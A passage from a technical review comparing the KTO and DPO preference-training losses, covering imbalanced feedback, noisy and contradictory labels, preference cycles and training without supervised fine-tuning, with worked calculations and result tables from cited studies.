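The choice of model weakens the result, though, whether or not training began with SFT. The test may have skipped SFT, since Ethayarajh and colleagues use the phrase "KTO-aligned" elsewhere for models that did. In that case DPO was a weak baseline, because without SFT, KTO beat DPO on Llama-7B by a statistically clear margin even with complete data. If SFT came first, the missing data had little benefit to reduce, because the researchers' first experiments found that preference training added virtually nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion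 parameters. Repeating the test on their 13- or 30-billion-parameter models, where preference training made a clearer difference, would have been more informative.

The imbalance was also moderate, since at one good example for every ten bad ones, only about 5% of random batches of 32 contain no good example.

### Dropping 99%

In 2025, Guo and colleagues made two imbalanced versions of Anthropic-HH, which has roughly 170,000 preferred and 170,000 rejected responses. One version kept all the rejected responses and 1% of the preferred ones, or about 1,700. The other kept all the preferred responses and 1% of the rejected ones. They trained Pythia-6.9B on each version with KTO and with the binary form of PRO, in which alpha sets the strength of the regularizer.

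Each method used the beta that worked best for it on the full data. The table shows each method's win rate against the responses crowdworkers preferred, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Method | 1% of good examples kept | 1% of bad examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 22.56% | 48.33% |
| PRO, alpha 2.5 (default) | 5.57% | 48.87% |
| PRO, alpha 10 | 35.24% | 50.64% |
| PRO, alpha 17.5 | 57.21% | 47.83% |
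| PRO, alpha 25 | 52.02% | 47.94% |

With few bad examples, all runs scored within three points of each other. With few good examples, KTO and the default PRO both produced a lot of repeated and meaningless text. Guo and colleagues suspected that the models had moved too far from the reference model, so they raised beta tenfold and then a hundredfold, which did not help. Raising alpha did help. With alpha at 17.5, PRO scored higher than the 53.37% it had scored on the complete data.

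KTO failed even though Guo and colleagues adjusted its class weights. They multiplied the loss on the scarce good examples by 100, which gives an effective ratio of 1:1, and did the same for PRO. That ratio is at the lower end of the range recommended by KTO's developers, Ethayarajh and colleagues, who found 4:3 best on imbalanced data that included Anthropic-HH. A 4:3 ratio would have meant a weight of about 133 on the good examples. This increase of a third might have helped, but it seems unlikely to have raised KTO's result from 22.56% to near 50%.

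Other experimental choices favored PRO over KTO. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method. Hugging Face warns that the highest learning rate KTO can tolerate falls as beta falls, and KTO's beta here was 0.03, well below the usual 0.1. This can't fully explain KTO's poor result, since raising beta did not fix it. But the researchers could choose from four values of alpha for PRO, while KTO has no equivalent setting, and they report no change to KTO's learning rate, effective ratio or batch composition.

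The mix of examples in each batch probably mattered a great deal. Each batch held 64 examples, and at a 1:100 ratio of good to bad, about 53% of random batches that size contain no good example. When a batch contains exactly one, that example carries 61% of the total weight.

PRO's best result doesn't show that less data is better, because it is the highest of four tries, while the 53.37% on complete data comes from an untuned run with the default alpha of 2.5. Before any preference training, Guo and colleagues had also put Pythia through SFT on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, apparently all of them. If so, the model had already imitated the good examples that the experiment later removed. A team with only 1,700 good responses could not start from such a model.

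These results do not contradict the 90% test, because the two groups used different models and baselines, and their ratios differed by a factor of ten. The newer test shows that weights that follow the rule are not enough at 1:100 when good examples are the scarce ones. PRO's result at the default alpha suggests that this is a risk of training on mostly bad examples and is not specific to KTO.

### The same asymmetry in a diffusion model

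*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) also found an effect in the same direction, but in a different kind of model. It adapted KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability that such a model gives to a whole response can't be computed, so the adapted method, called ELBO-KTO, uses an estimated lower bound instead.

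Jindal and colleagues trained a model on kto-mix-14k, a public mixture of good and bad examples. With a language model as the judge, it had an adjusted win rate of 65.9% against the starting model. They then removed some of the good examples and, in separate runs, some of the bad ones. Removing good examples hurt the model more. They considered this consistent with the KTO finding that an effective ratio slightly in favour of good examples works best.

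The result is useful because the model, data and judge all differ from those in the Pythia test, but it does not carry over directly to ordinary KTO because ELBO-KTO computes its reference point differently. It uses the average implied reward of the matched responses in the batch, so the more common class largely determines the reference point. Suppose a batch has 30 bad responses with implied rewards of −10 and 2 good ones at +10. The average is −8.75. With beta at 0.1, each bad response gets more than 99% of the maximum push and each good one gets 46%, before any class weights. Imbalanced batches therefore weaken the push on the scarce class, whichever class it is, and the weights have to make up for this as well as for the difference in class counts.

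Jindal and colleagues also prove bounds on training noise that grow with the square of the larger class weight. For the weight of 13.33 from the Llama-7B test, the bound on the variance of the loss is 178 times the bound for a weight of 1. This noise comes from estimating probabilities by sampling, which ordinary language models don't need to do, but the bound still illustrates how a large weight magnifies any error an example contributes.

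### Why missing good examples do more harm

Too little weight on the good examples can't explain the collapse at 1:100. Discarding 99% of the good examples at random and multiplying the loss on the rest by 100 gives the same average gradient at any point in training as the complete data, only with more noise. Scarce bad examples also add noise, but those runs did not collapse.

The difference probably comes from updates that contain only one class. An update on only good examples raises the probability of coherent text, much as SFT does, and a probability can't rise above 1. An update on only bad examples lowers probabilities, and log probabilities have no lower limit. The rejected responses in Anthropic-HH are mostly fluent answers that lost to slightly better ones, so making them less likely also makes fluent answers in general less likely, and text that nobody has judged more likely.

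Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training with KTO on good examples alone gave results close to SFT's when beta was small. Hugging Face advises a conservative learning rate when training on bad examples alone. Guo and colleagues relate training on bad examples to research on unlearning, which tries to remove unwanted behaviour from a model using negative examples. The most direct unlearning method lowers the probability of the unwanted text, and it often destroys the model. Guo and colleagues conclude from their own tests that unlearning undesirable responses is harder than learning desirable ones.

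KTO's reference point should in principle slow the damage. If the model moves far from its reference model, the true reference point rises, which weakens the push from both good and bad examples. But in this setting, nearly all the mismatched responses KTO uses to estimate the reference point are bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may learn to make bad responses less likely after any prompt, which makes the estimate too low. KTO clamps negative estimates to zero, so the estimate then stays there.

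For example, consider a bad response with an implied reward of −20 and beta set to 0.03, as in the Pythia test. If the true drift is 100 and the reference point reflects it, the response gets 10% of the maximum push. If the drift estimate is stuck at zero, the response gets 92%, so training on bad examples continues at nearly full strength after the model has gone wrong. When most examples are good, the mismatched responses are good too, and the estimate can rise as the model drifts towards them. Guo and colleagues do not discuss the reference point in their 1% tests, so this explanation remains untested.

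KTO is also poor at correcting a model that has already drifted. Guo and colleagues attribute KTO's decline late in training on complete data to this. Training on other examples may make a good response much less likely before its turn comes. The response then lies on the flat part of KTO's loss curve, where the gradient is small. With beta at 0.03 and the reference point at zero, a good response with an implied reward of −100 gets 18% of the maximum gradient, so a class weight of 100 acts like a weight of 18. This flattening can't be the main cause of the collapse, because PRO's loss doesn't flatten in the same way and PRO did even worse at its default setting.

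Raising alpha kept PRO from failing because alpha sets the maximum strength of the pull back towards the reference. Beta sets only how quickly that pull builds up as a response drifts. Raising alpha from 2.5 to 17.5 makes the maximum seven times larger, but raising beta a hundredfold doesn't change it relative to the push from the labels. KTO has no setting like alpha. The nearest substitutes are a lower learning rate, less surplus data, and batches that always include good examples.

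A related asymmetry may exist within preference pairs. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's loss is steeper with respect to the probability of the less likely response. If the winner is ten times as likely as the loser, the slope for the loser is ten times as large. They argue that DPO therefore concentrates on suppressing losers and overrates responses outside the training data. Their argument is weakened by the fact that the imbalance depends on the scale, since the two slopes are equal in size when measured against log probabilities. Ma and colleagues also say that the KTO researchers evaluated their method with equal class weights, but this overlooks the weight of 13.33 in the 90% test.

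The runs with few bad examples may look better than they are. A win rate of 48.33% shows that KTO didn't badly degrade the model, but not that the model learned anything from the 1,700 bad responses. With 99% good data, KTO resembles SFT on responses that Pythia had apparently already learned to imitate. If the model scored about 48% before preference training, the bad examples contributed nothing.

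### What a sound test at 1:100 would need

Removing 99% of one class in the Pythia tests both shrank that class and made the data imbalanced. A better design would include a small balanced dataset to separate the two effects.

| Good examples | Bad examples | What the run would show |
|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 170,000 | The result with nothing missing |
| 1,700 | 170,000 | The effect of scarce good examples |
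| 170,000 | 1,700 | The effect of scarce bad examples |
| 1,700 | 1,700 | Whether the surplus in the two lopsided runs helps or harms |

If KTO did better with 1,700 good and 1,700 bad examples than with 1,700 good and 170,000 bad, the extra bad examples would be hurting it, and it would be right to discard them. If the small balanced run also failed, the problem would be too few good examples, which no sampling scheme could fix. DPO should also train on 1,700 pairs, since a team with 1,700 good responses could build no more. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave DPO the complete pairs, and Guo and colleagues did not report DPO in the 1% tests.

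Before these runs, SFT should use only the good responses that remain in each dataset, and the researchers should report the win rate after SFT alone. Runs at 1:10 and 1:30 would show where the failure begins. Each method should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the researchers should choose its settings using prompts that are not in the final test. For KTO, the settings worth trying are the learning rate, beta, effective ratios from 1 to 1.5, and a fixed mix of good and bad examples in every batch.

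Several repeats are necessary, each with a different random 1%, because 1,700 examples with a weight of 100 can differ noticeably from one draw to the next. The test also needs about 1,600 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two models with win rates near 50%. The win rate should appear beside the average response length and the share of responses with repeated or meaningless text, so that readers can tell a mediocre model from a broken one.

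Randomly deleting good or bad responses is also an easier test than real scarcity. The responses that remain are a random sample of those in the full dataset, whereas the few complaints a product receives may be about unusual prompts. At least one run should therefore use data that was already imbalanced when people labelled it.

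## Noisy and contradictory labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues credit part of KTO's success against DPO to its handling of mistaken and contradictory labels. Readers can check the theory behind this claim by hand, but a direct experiment would need to train both methods on the same mistaken labels. Several studies have trained DPO on deliberately flipped labels, but a search found none that also trained KTO on them, although one may exist.

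### Flips, disagreements and cycles

A flipped label is the opposite of what a careful judge would have chosen, perhaps because the labeler misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. But when two people sincerely prefer different answers from the same pair, their labels conflict and neither is wrong.

A preference cycle needs at least three answers, and it can arise without any error. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

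Labels alone often can't show whether people disagree or some labels are flipped. If 60% of a large set of labels favour A over B, people may be split 60:40, or everyone may prefer A while 40% of the labels are flipped. A developer would probably want the model to give A every time in the second case, but might not in the first. DPO can reproduce the 60% in either case by giving A a slightly higher reward than B. It can't reproduce a cycle, in which most labels favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, because A's reward would have to be both higher and lower than C's.

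### The pull on a suspect example

If training has already made a response much less likely and the response is then labelled good, either the label or the model is wrong. The two losses differ in how hard they push the model towards such a label.

The scaled margin m is beta times the amount by which the model already agrees with the label. For DPO, that amount is the implied reward of the winner minus that of the loser. For KTO, it is how far the implied reward of a desirable response is above the reference point, or that of an undesirable response is below it. A negative margin means that the model has moved against the label. Apart from beta and the class weights, which multiply every example, DPO weights an example's gradient by 1 − σ(m) and KTO weights it by σ(m) · (1 − σ(m)).

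| Scaled margin | DPO weight | KTO weight | DPO weight divided by KTO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 56 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 8.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1.0 |

DPO and KTO give nearly the same weight to examples that the model already gets right. For examples that contradict the model, DPO's weight approaches its maximum while KTO's approaches zero. More generally, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a response's contribution to KTO's gradient goes to zero as its implied reward moves infinitely far from the reference point in either direction, provided that the gradient of its log probability stays bounded. They conclude that KTO avoids fitting noise, since a desirable example with a very negative implied reward may be mislabeled.

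The first row overstates the difference between DPO and KTO for split pairs. With beta at 0.1, a DPO margin of −4 is a gap of −40 between the two implied rewards. If the supposed winner is at −20, the supposed loser at +20 and the reference point at zero, each response has a KTO margin of −2. KTO's weight on each response is then 0.105, so DPO's weight is about nine times as large, not 56 times as in the first row.

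KTO's advantage also depends on the values of the implied rewards. Suppose both responses have become less likely during training, which is common, and the supposed winner is now at −50 and the supposed loser at −10. The gap is still 40, but the supposed loser is already below the reference point, as its bad label requires. Its margin is +1, and KTO pushes it further down with a weight of 0.197, even though it is the better response.

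KTO has no protection against wrong labels at the start of training, because every implied reward is zero, so a wrong label gets the same weight as a right one. It can discount wrong labels only after the right ones have moved the model, and only if the wrong ones don't form a pattern that the model can learn.

### The cost of discounting hard examples

KTO gives little weight to examples whose labels the model fits very poorly, whether those labels are wrong or correct. In a dataset where short answers usually get good labels, but long answers get them on legal questions, training on the common case may lower the probability of long answers everywhere. If a good long answer to a legal question then has a margin of −4, KTO gives it a weight of 0.018, and it would take about 14 such examples to match the weight of one at the reference point. DPO would give a pair with the same margin nearly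 full weight.

"Hard" here describes how an answer's probability changes during training. An unusual but correct answer starts with a margin of zero, however unlikely it is under the reference model, because the implied reward measures only the change from that model. The answer loses weight when training on other examples lowers its probability first.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower beta to counter underfitting, which also widens the range of implied rewards over which examples influence training. KTO's weight on an example falls to half its maximum about 18 units of implied reward from the reference point when beta is 0.1, and about 176 units away when beta is 0.01. The wider range lets the model learn more from hard examples, but also from mislabeled ones.

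One of their experiments nearly isolates the effect. They kept KTO's single labels but replaced its loss curve, 1 − σ, with DPO's −log σ. This gives examples the weights in the DPO column above. They trained the same fine-tuned Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with each loss. TyDiQA tests question answering in several languages.

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | HumanEval | TyDiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
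|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO with DPO's curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |

KTO with DPO's loss curve scored almost the same as DPO on all six tests, although it learned from single labels. In this experiment, nearly all of the difference between KTO and DPO came from the shape of the loss, not the label format.

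It's less clear that the shape of KTO's loss helps by filtering out noise. Nobody knows how many UltraFeedback labels are wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried ordinary KTO with beta at 0.01, where an example 40 units on the wrong side of the reference point still gets 96% of the maximum weight. The loss then filters out very little, unless the model drifts much further at the lower beta. The model still scored 54.0 on GSM8K, against 53.5 with beta at 0.1. It did better on HumanEval (33.2) and worse on BIG-Bench Hard (49.8). If ignoring bad labels were the main benefit, the GSM8K score would probably have fallen.

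### What random flips do to each loss

*ROPO* (2024) contains a theorem that DPO is not noise-tolerant. Let p be the true probability that one response beats another, and suppose that each label flips with probability η, which is below one half. With unlimited data, DPO's best fit gives the first response a probability of winning of

p + (1 − 2p) · η

If p is 90% and a fifth of the labels flip, the fitted probability is 74%. With beta at 0.1, the gap between the two responses' implied rewards shrinks from 22 to about 10. The better response still has the higher implied reward, but the model moves less than half as far towards it.

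The same calculation for KTO gives a different answer. Write u for beta times a response's distance above the reference point. If the response deserves a good label, its loss is 1 − σ(u) when the label is right and σ(u) when the label has flipped. These add up to 1, so the average loss is

(1 − 2η) · (1 − σ(u)) + η

The last term is a constant, and the factor in front shrinks every example's gradient equally. Random label flips therefore slow KTO down without changing which model gives the lowest loss. This is a stronger argument for KTO than the vanishing gradient, because it applies from the first step of training. It does assume that flips are equally likely in both directions, the class weights are equal and the reference point stays fixed.

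Class weights remove this protection. In the earlier example of 9,500 good labels and 500 bad ones, the team might weight good labels by λ_D = 1 and bad labels by λ_U = 19. If a share η of the truly good answers gets a bad label, the net push on a good answer is proportional to (1 − η) − 19η, or 1 − 20η. An error rate of 2.5% halves this push, and a rate of 5% eliminates it, because errors would then account for all 500 bad labels. When feedback is imbalanced, a developer should check the scarce labels first.

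Even when the best fit survives, noise makes it harder to find. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose rDPO, a version of DPO that corrects its loss for a given flip rate ε so that the effect of the flips averages out. They prove, for a simplified class of models, that the shortfall from the best model is of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Keeping this bound constant requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. That is 1.6 times as much at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. KTO's smaller push implies a similar cost, since the useful signal shrinks by the same factor while the randomness of the labels doesn't.

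These results describe average behaviour when data are plentiful. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which a large model can memorise. DPO's heavy weight on contradictory examples probably harms the model in this setting, because DPO keeps training it until it fits the flipped labels too.

### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that deliberately flipping 40% of the training pairs lowered DPO's preference accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, from 63.63% to 55.23%. Guessing gives 50%, so DPO lost about three fifths of its advantage over chance. The paper's own method, Dr. DPO, fell from 66.22% to 58.83%. The paper compared Dr. DPO with DPO, rDPO, IPO and conservative DPO, which lowers the target probability for every winner by the same amount.

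*CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of safety preferences, and kept the test data clean. Every method got worse as the flip rate rose, and plain DPO was highly sensitive. Conservative DPO and rDPO declined more slowly but still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. Both apply one correction to the whole dataset, and the paper suggests that this isn't enough when the wrong labels in a particular batch determine the update.

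The most recent experiment, in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), measures each model's win rate against a model trained with DPO for two epochs on clean labels, so 50% means the two did equally well. Over three rising levels of noise, DPO trained for two epochs fell from 50.0% to 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%. The paper's method, which weights pairs by how reliable they seem, stayed between 52.8% and 55.1%. After only one epoch, however, the same method fell from 48.8% on clean labels to 31.6% at the heaviest noise. One explanation is that a method can recognise suspect labels only after the model has learned something from the others, which would also apply to KTO.

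The same paper also reports simulations in which the true parameters were known. Reliability weighting reduced DPO's relative error (the distance from the true parameters, divided by their size) by 0.25 when label flips were random, but by only 0.14 when they depended on features of the example. Random flips are the standard test, but people's mistakes are more likely to depend on the example, for instance on how long or confident an answer is.

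*Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 50% and then 100% of the pairs. When every pair was swapped, DPO's scores on GSM8K and Arena-Hard fell to zero, while the paper's own method, TPO, held up better. Unlike noise, swapping every pair consistently trains the model to prefer the worse answer, so a method that learned perfectly from its labels should fail. TPO also trained on a separate clean set of good answers, so its result shows the value of trusted examples more than tolerance of bad labels.

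None of these results shows how KTO would do. A direct test would take a dataset with reliable labels, flip a known share of them, and train DPO and KTO on the same responses, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. It would need two kinds of flip. Swapping the winner and loser of a pair gives KTO two wrong labels but still leaves each prompt with one good and one bad response. Flipping single labels independently is closer to a stray thumbs-down, and it leaves some prompts with two good labels or two bad ones. Adding a third method, KTO with DPO's loss curve, would show whether the flat part of KTO's own curve helps.

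### Pairs that are almost ties

Some labels are unreliable because the two answers are about equally good. SHP, which takes its labels from Reddit votes, has many such pairs. Kim and colleagues found that the two answers' scores differed by 2 votes or fewer in a quarter of the pairs, by at most 7 in another quarter, and by 27 to 43,000 in the top quarter. They sampled equally from the four quarters, so half of their 55,000 pairs differed by 7 votes or fewer.

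After DPO training on this sample, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored lower on MT-Bench than it had after SFT, even though Kim and colleagues reported the best-scoring checkpoint for each method. But DPO raised the 2-billion-parameter version's score from 4.73 to 5.13, and the loss that takes margins into account raised it to 5.57.

They suggest that a one-point difference in GPT-4's ratings reflects a real difference in quality, whereas a small difference in votes may not. For two comments with 142 and 140 votes, the DPO model gave a 96% probability that the first was better, and the margin-trained model gave 69%. For a pair with 66 and 14 votes, where the evidence was much stronger, the DPO model gave only a 24% probability that the higher-voted comment was better.

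Kim and colleagues found that discarding the close pairs could help with SHP but made DPO worse on UltraFeedback. There, the model scored 7.40 with all the pairs, 6.93 without the 6% that were exact ties, and 7.07 with only the 35% whose ratings differed by more than two points. Conservative DPO, which treats every label as slightly doubtful even though only some are, also scored below plain DPO on UltraFeedback, at 7.12.

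Near ties are also a problem for KTO, because splitting the *Terminator* pair into single labels marks a comment with 140 votes as bad. Kim and colleagues suggest weighting binary labels using the logistic function of each response's score minus the median score, but did not test this.

### When people disagree about the same pair

The KTO paper has a theorem about contradictory preferences. A share p of judges, more than half, prefers answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if

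p^(1/β) · π_ref(A) < (1 − p)^(1/β) · π_ref(B)

then the best model under DPO gives the minority's answer, B, the higher probability. Under KTO with equal class weights, each update makes A more likely relative to B.

The DPO half follows from its loss. DPO's best fit reproduces the observed preference, so σ(β · (r(A) − r(B))) equals p. Solving for the ratio of probabilities gives

π(A) / π(B) = ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β) · π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)

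For a 60:40 split and beta at 0.1, the first factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. DPO's best model therefore favours the minority answer only if the reference model makes it more than about 58 times as likely as the majority answer. If the reference model gives the majority answer, A, 1% of the time and the minority answer, B, 60% of the time, DPO raises the ratio of A to B from 1:60 to about 0.96:1, so B remains slightly more likely.

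| Split between judges | Threshold with beta at 0.5 | Threshold with beta at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 55:45 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 60:40 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 75:25 | 9 | 59,049 |

Over 200 tokens, a factor of 58 is a difference of only 2% per token, and two recorded answers to the same prompt can easily differ by more than that. But a model almost never reproduces a particular long answer word for word, so it hardly matters which of the two is more likely. The theorem matters most for short answers, such as yes or no.

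It is also debatable whether DPO's behaviour is a fault. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60:40 split means A's reward exceeds B's by only 0.41. The RLHF objective, which DPO is meant to optimise, weighs that small advantage against a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and leaving B ahead is the correct solution. This is a bad outcome if the reference model's preference for B is poorly founded, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that their worst case needs both a narrow majority and a sufficiently unaligned reference model. If the preference is well founded, a narrow majority may not be reason enough to override it. A developer who wants less pull towards the reference model can lower beta.

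KTO's half of the theorem comes from adding up the split labels. A gets a good label with probability p and a bad one otherwise, and B gets the reverse. With both class weights at 1, the average loss for the pair is

1 − (2p − 1) · σ(u_A) + (2p − 1) · σ(u_B)

where u_A and u_B are the two responses' scaled distances above the reference point. This falls as A becomes more likely and rises as B does, at any p above one half. A 60:40 split pushes in the same direction as a unanimous one, with a fifth of the force. Unequal class weights change the picture. With λ_D at 1.33 and λ_U at 1, inside the recommended range for balanced data, a 55:45 split pushes both answers up, though A more than B when they are equally far from the reference point.

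In the ICML conference version of *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote that the best model under KTO would "deterministically produce" the majority's answer. In the revised version, they claim only that the update moves in that direction.

The weaker claim is safer because the stronger one depends on holding the reference point fixed. In principle that point is a divergence, which grows as the model concentrates on one answer. In the example above, the reference model gives A 1% of the time, B 60% and other text 39%. If the trained model always gives A, A's implied reward and the divergence are both 4.6, so A is exactly at the reference point. If it gives A half the time, other text half the time and B never, A's implied reward is 1.8 above the reference point and the loss is lower than if it always gives A. In practice no gradient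 flows through the reference point, so the updates keep favouring A.

Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that deploying such models widely could make people's preferences more alike. DPO doesn't represent the minority proportionally either. If 60% of preferences favor A over B and the reference model gives both equally often, DPO with a beta of 0.1 learns to give A about 58 times for every B. Only a beta of 1 would preserve the 60:40 ratio.

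### What happens to a cycle after splitting

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe their theorem as about intransitive feedback, but it covers two judges who contradict each other on one pair. The three judges from the beginning of this section produce a true cycle. Each answer wins three of its six comparisons, so splitting the comparisons into single labels gives it three good labels and three bad ones. With equal class weights, the good and bad labels push the answer in opposite directions with equal force, so the net push is zero wherever the answer sits on KTO's curve.

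DPO also learns no preference from this cycle, but for a different reason. Its loss is lowest when the three implied rewards are equal. If other training has pushed them apart, for example by raising A's reward 40 above the others, training on the cycle with DPO pulls them back together, while KTO leaves them where they are.

When preferences form an uneven cycle, some answers still get more good labels than others. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, with equally many comparisons of each kind. A then gets good labels in 65% of its comparisons, B in 50% and C in 35%. KTO pushes A up and C down, although most people prefer C to A. DPO's best fit ranks the three answers in the same order, because a Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons ranks answers by their total wins. Splitting the pairs in a cycle into single labels therefore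 loses nothing that DPO could have used.

Labels collected as good or bad can't form cycles, because nobody compares one answer with another. But the contradictory tastes that cause cycles in preference pairs can still show up as a mixture of good and bad labels on each answer.

### Correct labels, unequal counts

DPO can rank answers wrongly even when every label is correct. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that the result can depend on how often judges compare each pair. The DPO derivation assumes the model can set the probability of every response independently. A real model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so changing one response's probability changes others too. When no parameter setting fits all the preferences, DPO finds the best compromise that gives more weight to the pairs judges compared more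 often.

The example has one prompt and three responses. The best has a true reward of 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0. The model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there are unlimited comparisons.

If judges mostly compare the middle response with the worst, DPO has to raise the middle one above the worst. It can do this only by increasing θ, which lowers the best response. The table shows the calculation with beta at 1.

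| Pairs that judges compare | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Only middle and worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Only best and middle | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |
| All three pairs equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |

With some mixes of comparisons, DPO makes the model worse than it was before training, and more data with the same mix would not help. Gopalan and colleagues describe the counts in their example as highly imbalanced, but the imbalance doesn't have to be extreme. The effect begins once judges compare the middle and worst responses about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

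Splitting the pairs into single labels doesn't fix this. At the start of training, both losses push responses in the same proportions, so KTO with equal class weights also starts in the wrong direction at the same ratio of 3.6. Single labels collected without comparisons have a similar problem, because users rate some kinds of answer much more often than others.

Uneven counts are normal in public data. Many comments on a popular Reddit post can be paired with each other, which is one reason to limit the number of pairs per prompt, as Kim and colleagues did with a limit of five. As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implied reward of each recorded response, so that the model doesn't have to fit the preferences with its own parameters alone. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice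 questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two other losses that train on pairs, but not with KTO. The gain suggests that DPO's compromise lowers accuracy, but it does not show that uneven counts had reversed any rankings in UltraFeedback.

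## Skipping supervised fine-tuning

Most comparisons of DPO and KTO start from a model already trained with SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that a good enough pretrained model can go straight to KTO with no loss in quality, whereas DPO always needs SFT for its best results. If this is right, a team that has ratings but no example answers could still train a chat model. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that KTO can provide much of the benefit of SFT, because it also raises the probability of good answers.

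### Why DPO rambles on a raw model

A pretrained model continues text, so after answering a user's question it may write the user's next question and answer that too. SFT teaches it to stop after its answer, because every example answer ends with a marker that closes the assistant's turn.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models trained with DPO but without SFT tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, and their responses became much longer. With KTO and no SFT, average response length stayed roughly the same. They don't explain the difference, but it may come from how the two losses work.

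Both responses in a preference pair end with the same closing marker. DPO raises the winner's log probability and lowers the loser's with equal weight, so it trains the model toward stopping on one response and away from stopping on the other. The same applies to anything else the two responses share, such as an assistant's tone. Without SFT, the reference model is the raw pretrained model, which also rambles, so it doesn't help either.

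On split pairs, KTO's two pushes become unequal once both responses drift in the same direction, as in the earlier example with implied rewards of +5 and −5. The table extends that example to a larger drift, with the same beta (0.1) and class weights (1) but a reference point of zero.

| Implied rewards (good, bad) | DPO push up, push down | KTO push up, push down | KTO net push |
|---|---|---|---|
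| +5, −5 | 0.027, 0.027 | 0.024, 0.024 | 0 |
| −15, −25 | 0.027, 0.027 | 0.015, 0.007 | 0.008 up |
| −55, −65 | 0.027, 0.027 | 0.0004, 0.0002 | 0.0003 up |

The net upward push in the lower rows restores the probability of what the two responses have in common. If both responses had become more likely, the net push would be downward. The correction almost vanishes after a large drift, so KTO works better for preventing drift than for reversing it.

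Guo and colleagues tracked implied rewards while training a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the implied reward of preferred responses rose at first, then declined continuously, while KTO's implied rewards converged. Because the model had already been through SFT, these results are evidence of the drift but not of the rambling.

KTO also does something close to SFT on desirable examples, where its gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by the class weight and by β · σ(1 − σ). If β is 0.01 and the reference point is zero, that multiplier is still 79% of its maximum when the implied reward reaches 100, so it is nearly constant for most of training. This fits the results Ethayarajh and colleagues got when they trained with KTO on desirable examples alone. Averaged over six tests, SFT scored 29.7 and KTO with β at 0.01 scored 29.6. With β at 0.1, KTO scored 31.1, mostly because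 its GSM8K score was 12.5 instead of 1.0.

### When the reference point can be zero

KTO normally estimates its reference point from mismatched prompts and responses in each batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that developers can set it to zero instead if the reference model was trained with SFT on the same responses that KTO will treat as desirable. Because that model has already learned to give good answers, KTO mostly takes probability away from the undesirable responses and spreads it widely, so the model stays close to its reference. The researchers say the estimate is necessary if there was no SFT or if SFT used other data.

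For example, suppose a raw model is learning to write like an assistant, and this alone adds 30 to the implied reward of every response, good or bad, whatever the prompt. With the reference point at zero and beta at 0.1, a desirable response at +30 has a loss of only 0.05, although the model has learned nothing about what makes that response better than the others. Each response gets a gradient weight of 0.0045. Estimating the reference point from mismatched pairs would move it to about +30, because their implied rewards would rise too, and this would restore the maximum weight of 0.025.

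Fixing the reference point at zero lowered the GSM8K score by four points, which fits this rule. The model had gone through SFT on UltraChat before KTO on UltraFeedback, so the SFT data were not part of the KTO data. The BIG-Bench Hard score also fell by 3.6 points, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.1%. The losses should be larger for a model with no SFT, but the researchers didn't test one in this experiment.

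### The 2024 result on Llama

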